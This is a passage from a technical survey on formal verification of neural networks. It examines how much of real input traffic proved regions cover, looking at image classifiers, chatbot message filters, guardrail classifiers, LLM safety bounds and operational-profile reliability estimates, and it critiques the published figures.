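A generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, can replace the straight blend. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train one on pairs of clean and altered images. Given a clean image and eight numbers, it produces an altered version, for example with fog of a certain thickness and pattern. The region contains all the versions it produces when the eight numbers stay close to their typical values. The researchers join the model to the classifier and verify the two as a single network.

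*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark of this kind under the name "Real-world distribution shifts", and the 2026 competition still included it. Despite the name, it uses handwritten digits slanted by a computer. Wu and colleagues tested more kinds of change, each on 100 images that the network classified correctly. The table shows how many they certified at three limits on the distance of the eight numbers from their typical values:

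| Images and change | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |

These are verification rates, and the regions may contain very little of the fog. The model treats the eight numbers as independent draws from a bell curve. Fewer than one draw in 2,000 has all eight within 0.5 standard deviations of their typical values, so if all eight noticeably affect the image, even the largest region contains less than 0.05% of the fog that the model would add to a picture.

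A region is also only as accurate as the model that produces it. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) proposes checking this by measuring how close the region comes to an actual altered image. The average error was 0.005 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions such as fog, and 0.006 for photographs of rooms under different lighting. If the first figure is a mean squared error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, colour values are typically off by about 0.07, or 18 of 255 steps. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, that is a Euclidean distance of nearly 4, well beyond the radii of 0.141 to 2 at which image classifiers are usually certified. Most of the altered images would therefore be near the learned region but outside it, and a region widened enough to include them would be hard to verify.

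Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the generative model, and suggest that people inspect its images and the verifier's counterexamples. As with activation patterns, an unrealistic counterexample means that the region needs correcting, in this case by training the generative model further. When a proof succeeds, there is no counterexample to prompt a search for images that the model cannot produce.

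A learned model can also replace the camera altogether, so that a verifier can follow a car's movement from one image to the next. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, apply this to emergency braking in CARLA. They divide the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they try to prove that the car stops before the obstacle whatever images the camera model produces. They used an older camera model for greyscale images and a new one of their own for colour. The table includes a standard measure of how closely each model's images resemble frames it has not seen before, where 1 means identical:

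| Camera model | Resemblance | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, greyscale | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New model, colour | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The new model's inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof at least states which conditions it applies to. But Akinwande and colleagues note that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces", and even the camera in their comparison is simulated. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) likewise says that its proofs would need further guarantees to apply outside simulation. The only complete result in the table is for the older camera model, whose images have little of the original frames' structure. A greyscale version of the new model scored 0.713 on the same images, but the researchers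 reported no verification result for it.

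## Sentences sent to a chatbot: boxes in embedding space

Verifiers need continuous regions, but sentences, unlike images, don't vary continuously. No sentence lies halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?", for example, so researchers who verify language systems draw boxes around sentence embeddings. *NLP Verification* gives the most detailed measurements, for two small classifiers that could screen messages before a chatbot answers them. Boxes small enough to verify contained at most 2% of new sentences. Larger boxes contained up to 48%, but the verifier at first proved fewer than one in fifty of those boxes. The paper doesn't count the new sentences that fall inside the proved boxes alone, so verified coverage remains unknown.

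### From a sentence to 30 numbers

*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same group, describes the software behind these experiments. Sentence-BERT, a language model trained to give similar sentences similar numbers, turns each sentence into an embedding, here a list of 384 numbers. The software then rotates the data and keeps only the directions in which the sentences differ most, which leaves 30 numbers per sentence in *NLP Verification*. A small network with 128 hidden neurons uses these numbers to assign each sentence to one of two classes.

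The certificates cover only this small network. Even the basic version of BERT, a standard language model, has about 110 million parameters, and in 2023 Casadio and colleagues put the best verifier's limit at a few hundred thousand neurons. But the certificates can still be applied to actual sentences. The operator runs the language model on an incoming sentence and checks whether the resulting point lies in a verified box. If it does, the proof guarantees the classifier's answer, regardless of how the language model produced the point. Replacing the language model would change where every sentence lands in embedding space, so the operator would have to build and verify all the boxes again.

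Most points in such a box correspond to no sentence, a mismatch that *NLP Verification* calls the embedding gap. There are finitely many sentences of up to 30 words, and each is a single point, while a box contains infinitely many points. By contrast, every point in a ball around a photograph is an image, even if it looks like noise. A proof about a box may therefore cover almost no text that anyone could type. Refutations are also hard to interpret, because researchers generally can't turn a counterexample in embedding space back into a sentence.

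### Two kinds of question

The first data set, R-U-A-Robot, was chosen because some laws require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It has 3,400 questions that should prompt this disclosure, 680 of them ambiguous, and 3,400 other sentences. The second has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 other questions, collected from Reddit. The classifiers correctly label 93.6% of the R-U-A-Robot test sentences and 94.5% of the medical ones.

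The researchers built boxes only around robot questions and medical questions, because the messages in the "everything else" class share no common meaning. They propose using the classifier as a filter that passes the questions it recognises to a simple rule-based program, which could always give the same honest answer. Running the classifier already shows how it treats each message, so the proof is useful mainly before deployment, when engineers can use it to confirm that the filter will catch every wording whose embedding falls inside a verified box.

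This design limits coverage of total traffic. If one message in 200 asks whether the speaker is a robot, even boxes that contained all of these questions and no other messages would cover only 0.5% of messages. Coverage among the robot questions alone is a more useful figure, like the share of images of a 1 that follow the proved pattern for that digit.

### Small boxes and large boxes

*NLP Verification* introduces a measure called generalisability for how much of the language a set of boxes captures:

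generalisability = target sentences that lie in at least one box ÷ all target sentences

This is the calculation an operator would do with logged messages, except that the boxes need not have certificates and the target sentences need not come from users. In the main experiments, a program produced the target sentences by changing the original questions, for example by inserting letters ("Are yovu a robot?"), dropping or repeating words, or changing the tense. This gave 144,500 robot sentences and 11,209 medical ones. Some of the medical sentences came from Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites whole sentences.

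The table compares four kinds of box. The proved shares are for ERAN, an incomplete verifier, and a classifier with ordinary training.

| Boxes | Robot: boxes proved | Robot: new sentences inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes of radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes of radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
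| One box around all the questions | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

The small cubes have a very high verification rate but are almost useless as a filter, because the 989 cubes around medical questions contained only ten of the 11,209 new sentences. Cubes with ten times the radius contained far more sentences, but ERAN could verify hardly any of those cubes.

The single large box would also contain sentences of the other class, so the researchers shrank it. For each unwanted sentence, they moved one side of the box just past it, choosing the side that cut off the fewest wanted sentences. The smaller box held about half of the new robot sentences, but ERAN could not verify it. Splitting the questions into 50 to 250 groups, each with its own box, helped little, as ERAN verified at most 4.08% of those boxes.

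To build a box from rewordings of a question, the software embeds the question and its rewordings and takes the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. In an invented example with two coordinates, a question lies at (0.1, 0.5) and two rewordings lie at (0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.9). The box runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the second, so a new wording at (0.25, 0.6) falls inside it.

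In the medical results, the shape of a box matters as well as its size. The boxes around rewordings have on average 200 times the volume of the cubes of radius 0.05 and contain about the same share of new sentences, yet ERAN verified ten times as many of them as of the cubes. A cube extends equally far in every direction, including directions in which rewording hardly moves a sentence, and the classifier's answer may change there.

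On the robot data, the boxes around rewordings contained nine percentage points more of the new sentences than the cubes did. Part of this gain may come from repeated sentences. The researchers changed the tense of sentences both to build these boxes and to produce the new sentences, and a sentence with one verb may have only one past-tense version. That version would help to build a box and also count as a new sentence inside it.

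The robot boxes that contain 47.67% of the new sentences fill only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the smallest box that encloses the whole data set. *NLP Verification* prints this figure as a percentage, but it is the ratio of the two volumes, so the share is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ percent.

### Better training and a complete verifier

Many of the boxes around rewordings failed verification because of the classifier's training or ERAN's loose bounds. The researchers retrained the classifiers by repeatedly searching each box for the point where the classifier did worst and training on that point. They also tried α,β-CROWN and Marabou, the complete verifier that Geng and colleagues used for digits.

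| Training and verifier | Robot boxes proved | Medical boxes proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ERAN | 1.80% | 50.09% |
| Ordinary, Marabou | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| Robust, ERAN | 10.75% | 57.36% |
| Robust, Marabou | 45.12% | 82.24% |
| Robust, α,β-CROWN | not reported | 88.41% |

Robust training lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point on each data set. Adding the changed sentences to the training data did not work, and the share proved with ERAN fell to 0.24% for the robot boxes and to at most 28.59% for the medical ones. The search for the worst point therefore seems to matter more than the extra sentences, probably because that point usually does not correspond to a sentence.

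Marabou also proved more of the large cubes than ERAN did. For the classifier with ordinary training, it proved 37.96% of the medical cubes of radius 0.05, while ERAN proved 5%. After robust training on those cubes, Marabou proved 62.57% of the medical ones and 18.46% of the robot ones. The trade-off between provable boxes and useful boxes is therefore partly due to the limits of the tools, and the figures in the first table overstate it.

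### Why 47.67% is not coverage

The 47.67% counts every sentence in any of the robot boxes, proved or not. Multiplying it by the 45.12% of boxes that Marabou proved after robust training would give the share of sentences in proved boxes (21.5%) only if proved and unproved boxes held equally many sentences and did not overlap.

Suppose ten boxes contain 50 of 100 new sentences. Eight small boxes hold one sentence each, and two large ones hold 21 each. If the verifier proves only the small boxes, the verification rate is 80%. Multiplying that by 50% gives an estimated coverage of 40%, but only 8% of the sentences lie in proved boxes. Larger boxes are generally harder to prove and contain more sentences, so this method is likely to overestimate coverage. Overlaps between boxes could have the opposite effect, because a sentence in an unproved box still counts if it also lies in a proved one.

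A later experiment in *NLP Verification* does count sentences in proved boxes only. It built boxes from typing errors, word changes and rewrites by Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023. The best classifiers had these results with Marabou:

| Data set | Boxes proved | Sentences in proved boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 21.89% | 9,530 of 44,013 (21.65%) |
| Medical | 73.47% | 10,964 of 15,530 (70.6%) |

These sentences aren't new, however. Their totals exactly match the numbers of changed sentences that the researchers generated to build the boxes. Before the researchers filtered out poor rewordings, each sentence lay in the box it was used to build, so the share in proved boxes largely repeats the verification rate, which is why the two percentages in each row are so close.

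The published figures are therefore only upper limits on the share of new sentences that fall inside proved boxes. For the boxes around rewordings, the limit is 47.67% on the robot data and 28.74% on the medical data. For the small cubes, which ERAN nearly always proved, the limits are 1.95% and 0.09% respectively. Anyone with the saved boxes could quickly find the actual figures by recounting the new sentences with the unproved boxes left out.

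Even that would only measure coverage of machine-made sentences. Most of the changes are small errors, such as a swapped letter or a missing word, which probably leave a sentence close to its original. A user's question that means the same thing but uses entirely different words may be much further away. Vicuna's rewrites are more varied but often strange. For example, it changed the medical query "Hair loss!" to "Baldness is upon thee!", which few patients would type. A better test would be to count how many of the data sets' own test questions fall in boxes built only from the training questions, because people wrote many of the test questions.

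### Proved boxes with the wrong sentences inside

A certificate guarantees that the classifier treats every point in a box as a robot question, but some sentences in the box may not be robot questions. The language model may embed a sentence with a different meaning near the robot questions, or a rewording used to build the box may have changed the meaning. *NLP Verification* measures this with the embedding error, the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence of the other class.

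The researchers estimated this by changing the sentences of the other class in the same ways and checking whether any landed in proved boxes. None of the 12,709 medical sentences did. In the worst case on the robot data, three boxes contained 101 of the 40,270 sentences. One was "You a chump", shortened from "Are you a chump?".

The paper gives the embedding error for this case as 0.09%, or three boxes out of 3,400. But the three seem to include only proved boxes, because the count differs between classifiers tested on the same boxes. There were about 740 proved boxes, so the error rate among them was roughly 0.4%. That is still low, though the test can find only the errors that its own sentences reveal.

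The rewordings were a larger source of doubt. Two people checked 290 pairs of original and changed sentences. For Vicuna's rewrites of the robot data, one judged the label still correct in 78% of cases, the other in 70%. They often disagreed about which labels were still correct, partly because it is unclear which questions call for disclosure. The researchers then discarded rewordings whose embeddings pointed in a very different direction from the original's. This removed a third of Vicuna's rewrites of robot questions and raised the share of robot boxes that were proved from 15.92% to 21.89%.

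How much an embedding error matters depends on the filter's purpose. If a sentence about something else falls inside a robot box, the chatbot says unnecessarily that it is a machine. If the boxes were used to certify messages as harmless, the same error would let a dangerous message through even though the proof was valid.

Larger language models did not produce better boxes. Sentence-GPT has 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 22 million for the Sentence-BERT model, but Marabou verified at most 11.63% of its robot boxes and 24.92% of its medical ones. Its boxes were more than 50 orders of magnitude larger in volume than Sentence-BERT's.

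### Boxes inside safety classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply the box method to guardrail classifiers, which detect harmful messages sent to or from a language model. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each converts a message into a long list of numbers, computes a weighted sum of them and turns that sum into a score between 0 and 1. Messages that score above a threshold count as harmful.

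Verification covers only this last step, so the check is very fast. Interval propagation gives the lowest weighted sum in a box, and this bound is exact for a single sum. If the lowest sum gives a score above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, with weights of 2 and −1, no added constant, a first coordinate between 1 and 2 and a second between 0 and 3, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. That gives a score of 0.27, so the box fails at a threshold of 0.5.

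Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 10,000 harmful machine-written sentences from the ToxiGen collection. Every arrangement of boxes failed verification for all three classifiers. At least some of these failures occurred because the classifiers gave some of the sentences scores between 0.002 and 0.070, and a box can't pass if it contains a sentence the classifier already misses. Running the classifiers on the sentences would have shown this without a verifier. They report one verdict for each arrangement, so some boxes in the arrangements with several may have passed on their own, but the paper identifies no region that could count towards coverage.

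Kezins and colleagues test the boxes on sentences that were not used to build them, which *NLP Verification* does not. A single box built from 9,900 harmful sentences contained 83 of 100 others for GPT-2 but only 23 for Llama. They conclude that Llama, the larger model, spreads harmful content over a wider region. The number of coordinates could explain much of the difference. A new sentence has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the original 9,900 in any given coordinate, and GPT-2 has 768 coordinates while Llama has 4,096. If the coordinates were independent, the boxes would contain about 86% of new sentences for GPT-2 and 44% for Llama, even if both models spread harmful content in the same way.

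The paper also reports "certified coverage" of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These are shares of a mixture of bell curves fitted to approximate where harmful sentences lie, and they don't match the classifiers' results on actual sentences very well. Of 100 harmful test sentences, GPT-2 caught 85, Llama all 100 and BERT 86. BERT's figure rises to 100% at a lower threshold, but its accuracy falls from 90% to 70.5% because it flags many harmless sentences.

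### Bounds for single prompts and for averages

Other recent work bounds the behaviour of a whole language model, usually for one prompt at a time. A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so the bounds are on the probability of an acceptable answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes them by exploring the possible answers as a tree, always extending the most likely unfinished answer. Suppose the finished answers found so far have a total probability of 0.60 for acceptable ones and 0.15 for unacceptable ones. The remaining 0.25 is undecided, so the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.60 and 0.85.

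Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if this probability is at least 0.9 and risky otherwise. They tested five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, each combining a request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the task was to continue a text without toxic language, as judged by an automatic detector, they proved 142 prompts safe and 54 risky for Qwen3-4B, and one safe and 279 risky for Llama-3.3-70B.

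The 142 of 300 prompts proved safe come closest, among these results, to a coverage figure for a language model. The researchers drew the 300 at random from a stated set, so the share of that set they could prove safe for Qwen3-4B is between about 42% and 53%, with 95% confidence. But the set consists entirely of hostile prompts, and "safe" allows one answer in ten to be toxic. Each certificate covers a single prompt, so storing it helps only if somebody sends exactly the same text again. Certifying prompts on arrival would take about two minutes each, for answers of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words).

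*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also works on one prompt at a time. It derives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer by steering the model towards such answers, because random sampling rarely finds any in a well-trained model. Such a bound can prove that a prompt is dangerous, but it cannot prove that a prompt is safe.

Some certificates bound an average over prompts rather than certifying each prompt. *Lumos* (2025) draws independent prompts from a specified distribution, checks each answer and computes a confidence interval for the probability that an answer is safe. If all of 300 answers are safe, the 95% interval runs from 98.8% to 100%. The interval does not identify which prompts produce unsafe answers.

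*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the average error rate of safety judges, language models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. The bound combines the judge's error rate on a labelled sample with a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe the changes made in training. Shorter descriptions allow fewer possible judges, so it is less likely that one fits the sample by luck. An ordinary training update took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and the resulting bound was 100%, which guarantees nothing. With a more compact kind of update, which can take as few as 80 bits before encoding, the upper bounds on the judges' error rates on one large benchmark ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%, with 95% confidence.

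Average error rate and coverage measure different things. A judge could be wrong on 1% of messages without a proof for any particular one, and a filter with proofs for half its messages could still be wrong about many of the rest. The average error rate also applies only to the mix of prompts and answers that the sample came from. Lamb and colleagues note that it would have to be recalculated for a new system prompt, a different model or a change in what users ask.

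None of these works reports what share of a chatbot's logged messages falls inside verified regions. Their inputs were benchmark sentences, machine-generated variations of them, or deliberately hostile prompts.

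## Weighting small cells by how often they are used

To turn proofs about regions into a coverage figure, an engineer needs to know how often inputs land in each region. Software reliability engineers typically use an operational profile for this, which John Musa described in 1993. It lists what users do with a program and how often they do it. Suppose 80% of a cash machine's customers withdraw money, 15% check their balance and 5% make deposits. If a bug causes one deposit in ten to fail and nothing else goes wrong, the machine fails on 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of its uses.

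In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the same calculation to neural networks. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often inputs fall in each cell and how often the network errs there, multiply the two estimates for each cell, and add up the results. If the error rates come from a verifier, the sum gives coverage.

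### The chance of error on the next input

Their main example is a challenge set by the engineering company Siemens. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and a network has to sort the points into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The task is to give an upper bound on the probability that the network misclassifies the next point. With m cells, this probability is:

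λ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₘeₘ

Here pᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and eᵢ is the network's error rate within that cell.

The researchers measured the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, which was 0.004013. They then cut the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004, so that no cell could contain data points of both classes.

They estimated each pᵢ with kernel density estimation, which places a bell-shaped bump on every data point and averages the bumps into a smooth surface. The height of the surface at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area of 0.000016, gives the cell's probability. To estimate each eᵢ, they drew points uniformly at random from the cell, ran the network on them and counted the answers that differed from the cell's true label.

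Both estimates are uncertain, so the researchers also computed a variance for each product pᵢeᵢ and added up the variances. The 97.5% upper confidence bound on λ is its estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations.

### Coverage as a special case

To get coverage from this sum, set the error rate to 0 in every cell with a certificate and to 1 in every other cell. The sum is then the total probability of the unproved cells, which is 1 − c. This invented example has four cells of equal size:

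| Cell | Share of inputs | Measured error rate | Contribution to λ | Certificate? | Contribution to 1 − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 0% | yes | 0% |
| B | 25% | 0% | 0% | yes | 0% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 0% | no | 10% |
| D | 5% | 20% | 1% | no | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 1% | | 15% |

The estimated chance of error is 1% and coverage is 85%, although the verifier proved only half the cells. Cell C accounts for most of the gap between the 1% chance of error and the 15% of inputs left uncovered, because sampling found no errors there but the cell counts as uncovered without a proof. Both figures depend on the profile as much as on the proofs. If D received 25% of the inputs and B only 5%, the estimated chance of error would be 5% and coverage would be 65%.

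If each certificate proves that the network gives the cell's true label, the chance of error is at most 1 − c, here 15%. This limit doesn't hold if a certificate proves only that the network's answer is constant within the cell, because that answer may be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues estimated all their error rates by sampling, so none of their cells belongs to V. They do suggest using a verifier and, if it proves only part of a cell, setting the cell's error rate to the proved share. They must mean the unproved share, since otherwise proving more of a cell would raise its error rate.

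### Estimates far below the test error

The researchers also tried two invented data sets, one sparse and one dense. The table includes the average error rate with every cell counted equally, which amounts to weighting by area.

| Data set | Cells | Test error | Equal weights | Weighted by profile | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
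| Dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

On the Siemens data, weighting by the profile raises the estimate by almost two thirds. The points are densest near the middle of the square, where the classes meet and the network makes most of its errors.

However, all three upper bounds are lower than the test error. If the test points come from the operational distribution, the test error is a direct estimate of λ. The test error is nearly four times the upper bound for the Siemens data and nearly ten times for the sparse data. Chance could not explain such gaps unless the test sets were tiny. Zhao and colleagues' treatment of empty cells is a likelier explanation for the low cell error rates than the network robustness they infer.

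An empty cell contains no data points, so nobody knows its true label. The researchers run the network on random points in the cell and take its most common answer as the truth. This assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its answers all agree and the estimated error rate is 0, even though a labelled test point there would reveal the error. With two classes, the estimated error rate for an empty cell cannot exceed 50%. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is strong and that people may have to label regions where the network does very badly.

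Empty cells are less of a problem for coverage, because proving that the network's answer is constant across a cell requires no label. An empty cell with such a certificate adds its probability under the profile to c.

### Four assumptions behind the sum

The method requires a minimum distance between classes. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on image collections, where this distance was several times the radius of the balls that researchers usually verify. In the two-dimensional examples, the measured distance seems to depend on the amount of data. It was 0.002001 for the dense data set, about half the Siemens figure, which is why that set needed four times as many cells. If two classes actually touch, the measured distance will keep shrinking as data accumulate. Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring it again during operation and redrawing the cells if it changes much.

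Separation is supposed to ensure that each cell has a single true label. If new data still put two labels in one cell, the researchers set its error rate to 1. This is cautious and has little effect as long as such cells are rare.

The data must also represent real use. Developers often collect equal numbers of examples of each class so that a network learns them all. If one road sign in a thousand is a stop sign but a tenth of the data set shows stop signs, the profile gives them 100 times too much weight. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method and suggests correcting the data with records from similar products, simulations and expert judgement. This is feasible because the profile needs no labels.

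Finally, the formula for the upper bound treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which they can't be. Each bump in the density estimate has a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so one data point affects thousands of cells. Independent errors in 62,500 cells mostly cancel out, but if the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation could be up to √62,500 = 250 times as large. The Siemens bound would then rise from 0.490% to about 0.69%, still far below the test error of 1.80%, so dependence between cells doesn't explain that gap. (These figures treat the paper's "variance" column as standard deviations, because the published bounds don't follow from it otherwise.) Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and keep it mainly to make the mathematics manageable.

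### Too many cells for images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Cutting each of 30 coordinates into 250 pieces would give about 10⁷² cells. Cutting each pixel's range in half for a 784-pixel MNIST digit would give about 10²³⁶.

Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed the images with a variational autoencoder, which reduces an image to a few numbers and can rebuild an approximate image from them. They used eight numbers per image for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, divided the compressed space into cells and kept only the most probable ones. They then rebuilt images from sample points in each remaining cell and estimated the error rate within a small pixel distance of each image.

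| Images | Cells kept | Test error | Equal weights | Weighted by profile | Time per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 0.43 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | 6.74 s |

Checking the cells one after another would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. The estimates for both datasets exceed the test error, probably because small pixel changes easily alter these networks' predictions. The paper gives no confidence bounds for the estimates.

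The omitted cells add further uncertainty. The researchers suggest keeping enough cells to hold, say, 99% of the probability and counting everything else as an error, but they don't report how much probability the kept cells held. If those cells held 90%, this rule could add up to ten percentage points to the estimate.

Replacing the sampling with proofs would not give a useful coverage figure for these images. The balls surround rebuilt images, which are blurrier than the originals, so most real photographs would probably lie outside them. Compression makes the profile easier to estimate, but it doesn't reduce the number of pixel regions that need checking.

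Dong and colleagues check only a random sample of balls, each centred on the reconstruction of one data point. They average the error rates, weighting each ball by the estimated density at its centre. If every ball has the same chance of selection, this counts density twice, because the data set already contains more of the common inputs. Suppose 90 of 100 images show daytime scenes and the other ten show night scenes, and the density is nine times as high for daytime scenes. If the network is always right on daytime images and wrong on half the night images, its true error rate is 5%. The weighted average is 10 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ (90 × 9 + 10 × 1), or 0.6%.

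The method was tested on object recognition for a simulated underwater vehicle and on a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Training the robot's network to resist small pixel changes cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 and also lowered its estimated reliability. Measuring robustness alone would not have shown this loss.

A profile also helps testers decide where to look for errors. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers waste effort on adversarial examples that users will rarely encounter, and propose searching for those likely to occur in operation.

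### Verifiers that add up probabilities

Some verifiers take a probability distribution as an input and do the weighting themselves. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with one box that contains the whole input space. Bound propagation either proves that every output from the box is safe, proves that every output is unsafe, or leaves the box undecided. The program splits the undecided boxes that hold the most probability and repeats the check on the pieces. At any time, the probability of a safe output lies between two limits:

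lower limit = total probability of the safe boxes

upper limit = 1 − total probability of the unsafe boxes

The lower limit is the probability that an input drawn from the given distribution falls in a safe box, and the gap between the limits is the probability that it falls in an undecided box.

The program has to compute the probability of each box quickly. If the coordinates are independent, this is the product of one probability per coordinate. For five independent, normally distributed coordinates, a box within one standard deviation of the mean in every coordinate holds 0.683⁵, or about 15%, of the inputs. The method also works with mixtures of distributions and models in which some variables depend on others.

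Boetius and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, with inputs spread evenly over the region being checked. They checked one of the ten standard properties, which concerns the "clear of conflict" advisory. The values in the last column come from an exact method that took 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network.

| Network | Proved safe after 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | Exact safe share |
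|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 97.08% | 97.74% | 98.25% | 98.57% |
| 4,9 | 96.69% | 98.45% | 99.71% | 99.85% |
| 5,8 | 95.87% | 96.90% | 97.43% | 97.80% |

Most of the region is easy to verify, and the remaining time is spent near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Because the inputs are spread evenly, these percentages are shares of volume.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) splits the space more selectively. It samples inputs, keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety boundary, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's cuts divide the space into boxes and tend to follow the boundary, so the boxes elsewhere stay large. The verifier CROWN then checks each box, and the paper calls the proved ones "probabilistic hulls".

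On nine ACAS Xu networks, with inputs following a bell curve, the method proved that 91.3% to 98.5% of the probability was safe and left 1.5% to 7.6% undecided after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool, left 4.6% to 12.0% undecided and took 145 to 747 seconds. The method stopped splitting a box once its probability fell below 0.001%, so an undecided share of 7.6% must consist of at least 7,600 boxes.

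The paper also reports that branch and bound failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. This comparison used a basic version that always halves a box along its longest side, whereas Boetius and colleagues choose which side to split by estimating the benefit. An unfinished run can still provide valid limits. In a second comparison, on networks trained to imitate those from ACAS Xu, the basic version left between 1.6% and 23.2% undecided after at most 30 minutes, while the new method left between 1.4% and 7.8%.

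More input coordinates make the task much harder. For networks with nine inputs that control a simulated rocket landing, the new method left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided. Some of the difference is because the method stopped splitting earlier for these networks, at 0.1% per box. Marzari and colleagues also say that splitting the space with a single tree can produce so many fragments that the computer runs out of memory.

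*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on whether a neuron is active instead of dividing the input space directly, which gives regions like the activation patterns used for handwritten digits. It outperformed earlier methods on networks with many inputs, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. The regions are not boxes, so their probabilities are harder to calculate. The calculation is manageable for a normal distribution, but other distributions may require random sampling, which makes the bounds statistical estimates.

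### The distribution is an assumption

None of these tools checks whether the distribution it receives describes real inputs. The limits that Boetius and colleagues say hold "with absolute certainty" depend on the distribution being right. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) say explicitly in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* that their sampling method requires a distribution that is known or modelled well enough. The 2026 paper uses bell curves because they are the most popular model of noise, but their popularity isn't evidence that they describe the encounters aircraft actually have.

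A small error in the assumed input distribution can cause a large error in the estimated share of inputs that fall outside a verified region. Suppose a verifier has proved a one-dimensional box that extends three units either side of the mean. If we assume the inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the calculated coverage is 99.7%. If the true standard deviation is 1.5, coverage is 95.4%, and inputs fall outside the box about 17 times as often as calculated.

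Boetius and colleagues come closest to using a real profile, in a test based on US census data. They fit a probability model to variables such as age, education and working hours, then check whether a small network predicts high incomes for women at least 80% as often as for men. The check took less than 30 minutes with seven variables but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations. The tool does not test the fitted model, so the result applies to the actual population only if the model fits it well.

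The proofs don't depend on the input distribution. An operator who keeps the list of safe boxes can recalculate coverage for a new profile by adding up the boxes' new probabilities, without running the verifier again. But the program split boxes according to the old profile, so it may have left large undecided boxes where inputs used to be rare. If the new inputs fall there, the operator will have to resume verification to recover the lost coverage.

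## Estimating coverage from logged inputs and after the inputs change

An operator with a log of past inputs can estimate coverage by calculating the fraction that fall inside V, without estimating how densely inputs fall in each cell of the input space. This estimate applies to the period the log covers. If the inputs later change, the operator can reweight the log, calculate a guaranteed minimum for coverage, or repeat the count on new inputs.

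Take an invented example. A camera network has logged 10,000 independent inputs:

| Weather | Inputs | In V | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 7,760 | 97% |
| Fog | 2,000 | 1,440 | 72% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,200 | 92% |

### How precise a count is

If inputs are independent, the number K of N logged inputs that lie in V follows a binomial distribution. For large N, the 95% confidence interval for coverage is approximately:

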